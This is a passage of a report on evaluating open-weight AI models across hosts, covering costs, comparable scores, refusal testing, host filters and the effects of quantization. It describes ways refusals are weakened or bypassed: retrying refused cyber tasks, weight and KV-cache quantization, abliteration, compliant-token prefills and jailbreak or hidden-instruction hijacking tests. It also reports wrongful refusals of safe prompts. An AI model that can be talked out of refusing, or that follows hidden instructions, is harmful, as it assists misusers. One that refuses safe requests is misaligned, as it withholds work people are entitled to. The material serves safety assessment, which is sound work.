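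The V4 Pro figure depends heavily on caching. In May, DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens of new input and $0.0145 per million tokens of cached input. At those prices, 100 million input tokens would cost $1.45 if all came from the cache and $174 if none did. AISI's $1.19 is lower than either, so it probably reflects a later price cut and a run whose input was almost entirely cached. A customer whose host gave no discount for cached tokens could pay more for V4 Pro than for Opus.

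Testers who avoid DeepSeek's API to keep their questions secret face the same problem, because they can't combine another host's privacy with DeepSeek's prices. A fair cost comparison takes the price, token counts, failed requests and score from the same endpoint.

### Scores that can be compared

To compare two developers' trained models, an evaluator can compare the open model's reference score with the closed model's score on its developer's API. The evaluator should run both models in the same harness, using each developer's recommended settings. If safeguards block part of the test, the evaluator should either turn them off for the closed model or count the refusals separately. The comparison is imperfect because the closed API may include hidden prompts or other components that the reference deployment lacks.

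A buyer needs the scores of two named endpoints from about the same date, with the safeguards and default settings that customers get. For this purpose, it is fair to compare a third-party host's endpoint with a closed developer's API, as long as the result is labeled with the host's name. If the buyer can choose freely among hosts, the comparison should use a good host for the open model, at the price that host actually charges.

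The highest scores of an open and a closed model are comparable only if both models had a similar number of attempts or the evaluator has rerun each model's top-scoring deployment. Otherwise the model with more attempts, usually the open one because it has many hosts, benefits more from luck.

Scores that developers publish for their own models often come from different harnesses. On agent tasks, the difference in harness can change scores by more than the gap between the models. The same problem arises when evaluators compare an open model's published score with a closed model's score that they measured themselves, and this comparison favours the open model if its developer chose the better harness.

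## Capability and safety assessments of open models

Someone assessing the risks of an open model needs a different score depending on whether they want to know what a capable misuser could do with the weights, how readily the model refuses harmful requests as released, or what the public gets from a particular host.

The highest attained score comes closest to measuring misuse potential. It is still likely to be an underestimate, because a misuser can alter the weights as well as choose the deployment, for example by training the model to stop refusing. Let M(w) be the set of all versions of the weights w that the misuser could afford to make. The misuse potential is then

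max S(w′, d, h), over all w′ in M(w) and all d and h available to the misuser

An assessor can try only a few of these combinations, so a low result is weak evidence that the weights are harmless.

A refusal rate is a benchmark score for which the harness counts refusals instead of correct answers. The reference score, measured without added filters, is the right figure for how often a model refuses as released.

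The public gets a dated score for a named endpoint, including the effects of any filters and instructions the host adds. Averaging scores across hosts can mislead. If nine of ten hosts block every request for malware and the tenth blocks none, the average blocking rate is 90%, but anyone who tries all ten hosts will find the one that allows the request.

### Errors in either direction

Deployment faults usually lower capability scores, which makes a model look less dangerous than it is. The effect can be much larger on long agent tasks than on single questions. If each message has an independent chance ε of a fault that ends the run, a run of n messages finishes with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. ExploitBench, for example, tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, and CAISI allows 300 messages per task. With ε at 1%, only 5% of full-length runs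 would finish, and with ε at 0.1%, 74% would. A 1% fault rate would lower the score on a test of single questions by about one point. Agents recover from many faults, so real losses should be smaller.

The same faults can make a model look safer on a refusal test, because an empty reply contains nothing harmful. They can also distort hijacking tests, which hide an instruction in an email or document and check whether the agent follows it. If the server discards the agent's tool calls, the attack fails even when the model followed the instruction.

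| Deployment problem | Capability test | Refusal or hijacking test |
|---|---|---|
| Empty or shortened replies | Score too low | Can look like refusals |
| Broken tool-call parser | Agent tasks fail | Harmful actions fail too, so the model looks safer |
| Very coarse quantization | Score usually too low | Refusals can rise or fall |
| Safety instructions from the host | The model may decline dangerous tasks | Refusals usually rise |
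| Input filter at the host | Some tasks never reach the model | Blocks can look like refusals |

Testing a model on harmless tasks similar to the harmful ones helps to distinguish a safe model from a broken endpoint. *When Refusals Fail* (2025), a study of agents with very long inputs, measures performance on both. If an agent fails both, its failure on the harmful tasks is no evidence of safety. This comparison was useful because the study accessed DeepSeek-V3.1 through OpenRouter and chose its access routes by availability and cost.

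### Where the assessors ran the models

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models on its own servers rather than through third-party hosts or the developers' APIs. It expected hosted results to differ "especially for security and safeguards evaluations". A host's filter may determine whether a request for malware gets an answer but have no effect on a physics question.

For its refusal tests, CAISI left the closed models' system-level safeguards on, as they are for the public, and ran GLM-5.2 without any added safeguards, as a person who downloads it would. This is a reasonable way to compare what people can obtain, but not how well the developers trained their models to refuse, because the closed models' results also depend on those safeguards.

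GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused during ten ExploitBench tasks. CAISI ran the same model on its own servers in both tests, so the type of request can account for a difference this large. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found the model refused none of its offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks. Anyone who finds two very different refusal rates for GLM-5.2 should compare the tasks before suspecting the host.

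Refusals can also hide capability. SaferAI could not finish its cyber benchmark on the closed model Claude Opus 4.7 because the model consistently refused. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused short cyber tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, but AISI got past the refusals by repeating the tasks a few times. If a model refuses a task 70% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that it accepts at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. A refusal rate from single attempts can therefore greatly overstate the protection against somebody who keeps asking.

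AISI did not run the open models through their developers' own services. It thinks its setup probably understates their maximum capability slightly, because it did not look for prompts, tools or other optimisations that might have improved their results. This limitation comes more from the harness than from the hosting, though an unnoticed hosting fault would also make the models look less capable.

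GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's 70 short cyber tasks. CAISI used different tests and also found GLM-5.2's cyber ability to be close to that of Opus 4.6. Because the two results agree, a severe fault in either institute's deployment of the model is unlikely, but both could still have underestimated it by several points.

In June 2025, METR tested six DeepSeek and Qwen models on hosts it reached through OpenRouter, running each model eight times on each of 131 tasks. Its report gives the temperature for each model but doesn't name the hosts. The API was too unreliable for METR to give Qwen2.5-72B more than 2 million tokens per run, and this was the only one of the six models that METR expected to benefit substantially from a higher limit. METR estimated that Qwen2.5-72B had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a human expert about five minutes, a figure that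 may be too low partly because of the hosting.

METR still uses hosts but now describes choosing them more carefully. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR looks for a provider with "stable, correct inference" that keeps no data, then tries the model on a small development set and fixes spurious failures before starting the main test. This may reveal a bad host, but a fault that lowers scores without causing obvious errors could go unnoticed. Kimi K2 Thinking, added in November 2025, was the most recent open model in METR's list of updates up to May 2026.

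### Testing Kimi K3 before its release

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on 23 July, so they had to test a deployment that Moonshot ran or approved. The setup of that deployment limited which tests they could run.

K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. It never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious result an attack can have, while the most capable models achieved it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

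K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. That result is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%, so even three successes in ten with the released weights would not show that the earlier deployment had reduced the model's performance. Comparing the average number of steps would be more sensitive because every run contributes to the average.

Moonshot has since released the weights, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports, and AISI had said it would test them on the same basis as other open models. By early December 2026, neither institute appeared to have published a score for the released weights. The closest substitute is Artificial Analysis' accuracy index, in which Moonshot's endpoint matched a reference deployment built from the weights. This makes a large difference in general capability between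 the endpoint and the weights unlikely, but the index doesn't test refusals or exploit development.

The joint assessment also reports a score of 24% on ExploitBench for an older model, GLM-5.2, without explaining why this differs from CAISI's earlier result of 21.4%, which had a standard error of 0.9 points. If the new result has the same standard error, the difference has a standard error of 0.9 × √2, or about 1.3 points. Chance alone would produce a gap of 2.6 points or more in about 4% of cases, though this is approximate because the 24% is rounded. A change in the setup is therefore plausible. CAISI had used its own version of ExploitBench, with a setting called AutoNudge switched on, so the harness could have changed as well as the deployment.

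K3 leads GLM-5.2 by 8 points if GLM-5.2's score is 24%, and by 10.6 points if it is 21.4%. The 8-point lead is safer to quote because it compares two scores from the same assessment.

### Quantization and refusals

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, found that quantization can weaken a model's refusals with little loss of text quality. Assessors often check a quantized model on general benchmarks and assume that its refusals are intact. The study covered 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In ten combinations, refusals of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points while a measure of text quality fell by at most about two points. The worst case was a 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 1B, whose text quality rose.

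The damage depended on the quantization method. Seven of the ten cases came from two common 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, and the other three came from versions with only two or three bits. In GGUF, another family of formats, versions with five to eight bits changed refusals by less than 3 points.

Quantization can also make a model refuse more. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, preregistered the main tests and compared three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their 4-bit versions. On 400 jailbreak prompts, which try to talk a model out of refusing, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% in its original form and 34.8% at 4 bits. The 4-bit version also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm.

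Another of Kaya's tests supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer to 562 harmful requests and let the model continue. An AI judge found harmful content in 24.2% of the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B's responses, up from 18.0%. Human labels suggested a larger increase of 19.4 points, but with a 95% interval from 6 to 33 points. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

Kaya tested whether any errors of this size would have the same effect by adding random errors as large as the rounding errors. The random errors had an average effect close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real rounding errors reversed the direction of the change. The effect therefore depends on the specific pattern of rounding. A different 4-bit conversion, from the program llama.cpp, changed neither Llama's nor Qwen2.5's behaviour. Users can't tell from a "4-bit" label on an endpoint whether its refusals will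 be stronger or weaker.

Averaging over models can hide these changes. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) measured how often several small models wrongly refused 250 safe prompts. The average was 18.6% at 16 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits, but the rate rose by 22.4 percentage points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 percentage points for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

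A host can also quantize the cache while leaving the weights alone, so a check of the weights file wouldn't reveal the change. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) measured the effect on refusals of 320 harmful requests. These are the refusal rates for five of the models:

| Model | 16-bit cache | 8-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 51.9% | 50.6% | 49.7% | 32.8% | 16.6% |
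| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8% | 72.2% | 73.1% | 71.6% | 13.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3% | 64.4% | 65.0% | 76.6% | 34.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.6% | 33.8% | 33.4% | 32.2% | 18.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 37.5% | 36.2% | 38.4% | 35.9% | 6.6% |

An 8-bit cache, which Artificial Analysis uses in several of its reference deployments, lowered refusals by less than 2 points for these models. With a 4-bit cache, total refusals still looked stable, but individual decisions changed. Mistral-7B began to comply with about 23 of the 114 requests it had refused before. Its total refusals fell by only 7, so it must have started refusing about 16 others. A stable total therefore doesn't show that a model still refuses a particular dangerous request.

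CAISI's replication checks for the 8-bit GLM-5.2 covered science and mathematics, so they don't show that its refusals were intact. Kaya and others found only small changes at 8 bits, which is reassuring, but they tested much smaller models. A host that serves gpt-oss-120b or Kimi K3 in its native 4-bit format adds no new rounding errors to the weights.

### Instructions and filters added by a host

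A host can place its own system prompt ahead of a user's request. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested how such prompts affect 13 models. The prompts had eight aims, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification.

They separated a model's ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones, d′, from its reluctance to refuse, c. If H is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, F is the share of safe requests that it refuses, and z is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ, then

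d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The average c was 0.553 with prompts that encouraged direct answers and 0.302 with prompts that encouraged refusal, and all 13 models moved in this direction. Changes in d′ were smaller and less consistent. For a model with d′ fixed at 2.4, this change in c would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%. A host could thus make an open model look more cautious without making it better at recognising danger. (The three closed models in the study answered only 28 to 30 requests each, so the evidence for them is thinner.)

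Some prompts have much larger effects. *MinorBench* (2025) tested six models and found that, without child-safety instructions, most refused fewer than 10% of requests unsuitable for children. Explicit instructions greatly raised the refusal rate for nearly all of the models.

A filter can block a request before the model receives it. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) describes such a filter on a free gpt-oss-120b endpoint hosted by OpenInference and accessed through OpenRouter. The model's task was to classify 6,675 prompts, most of them harmful, without carrying them out. The endpoint rejected 123 prompts, 115 of them from a single set of 520. The same prompts failed every time while harmless requests succeeded, which is strong evidence of a content filter.

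Suppose an assessor used those 520 prompts for a refusal test, and the weights alone would refuse 208 of them, or 40%. If the assessor counted the 115 blocked prompts as refusals, the measured rate could be anywhere from 40% to 62%, depending on how many the model would have refused anyway. Leaving them out wouldn't solve the problem, because the rate could then be anywhere from 23% (93 of 405), if the model would have refused all 115, to 51% (208 of 405), if it would have refused none.

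This filter returned an error code, which made its blocks identifiable. A filter that returns a polite refusal is much harder to detect. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests biological research prompts, reports a suspected filter in front of Claude Opus 4.7 because the refusal rate stayed between 94.4% and 100% under different system prompts, whereas one prompt change moved the rate for Nova Pro, another closed model, by 86.7 points. But steady refusals could also come from the model's training. With an open model, an assessor can check which explanation is right by running the weights without the host's software.

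### What a misuser can remove

A host's filter screens only the requests sent through that host. Suppose the filter lets through 1% of harmful requests and the model, without the filter, complies with 60%. If the two rates are independent, the hosted service complies with 0.6% of harmful requests. Anyone who runs the weights on a rented server gets the 60% compliance rate and can then try to remove the remaining refusals. The Next Web notes that Z.ai's protections for its hosted service no longer apply when somebody else runs GLM-5.2.

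Abliteration can remove a model's refusals by finding and suppressing a direction in its internal activity associated with refusing. CAISI did not test weights altered this way, and it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound because they measure misuse through prompts alone. A high refusal rate in its tests is therefore evidence about the released model, but not about how much a determined misuser could get from it.

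A change to the model's abilities affects every host. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights, and that it removed cyber-related data from training while keeping the model's general coding skills.

A low cyber score from one host wouldn't confirm the reduction in K3.1 Pro's cyber skills, since a broken tool-call parser could produce the same result. General coding tasks are a useful control. If the model does well on them but poorly on cyber tasks in the same deployment, the loss probably comes from the weights. The assessor would still need to test whether further training can restore the missing skills.

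### The case against always self-hosting

Running every model on one's own servers is expensive. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026). At 4 bits each, the parameters alone would take up 1.4 terabytes, and the total is higher because Moonshot left some of them in 16 bits. A small research group may have to choose between testing through a host and not testing at all. Assessors can rent processors for a short time, as CAISI did, but they also need engineers who can configure the model correctly. A self-hosted deployment can have the same faults as a commercial one, as the early Kimi K2 results on vLLM showed.

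Self-hosting can also delay results. METR says an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks even when it uses a host. A warning is most useful before an open release, because nobody can withdraw the weights afterwards, but outsiders usually have no weights to run at that point. The assessment of Kimi K3 shows the value of testing early through whatever access is available. Evaluators should label such a result as provisional and repeat at least part of the test when the weights come out.

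The strongest objection to self-hosted tests is that they can miss what most people encounter. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* describes how releasing weights lets a developer with limited hardware rely on other companies to serve its model. If those companies add filters, or use a format that weakens refusals, a self-hosted test won't show the effect. An assessor concerned with public use therefore has to test the model on those hosts, including obscure ones with few safeguards.

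An assessor could measure an open model's dangerous capabilities once, on a carefully checked deployment, instead of running every expensive test at every host. The assessor could then send a smaller set of harmful and harmless requests to many endpoints. Sending the same requests to the self-hosted weights would show which refusals come from the model and which appear only at a host. Hosts can change their filters at any time, so the assessor would need to repeat the smaller test.
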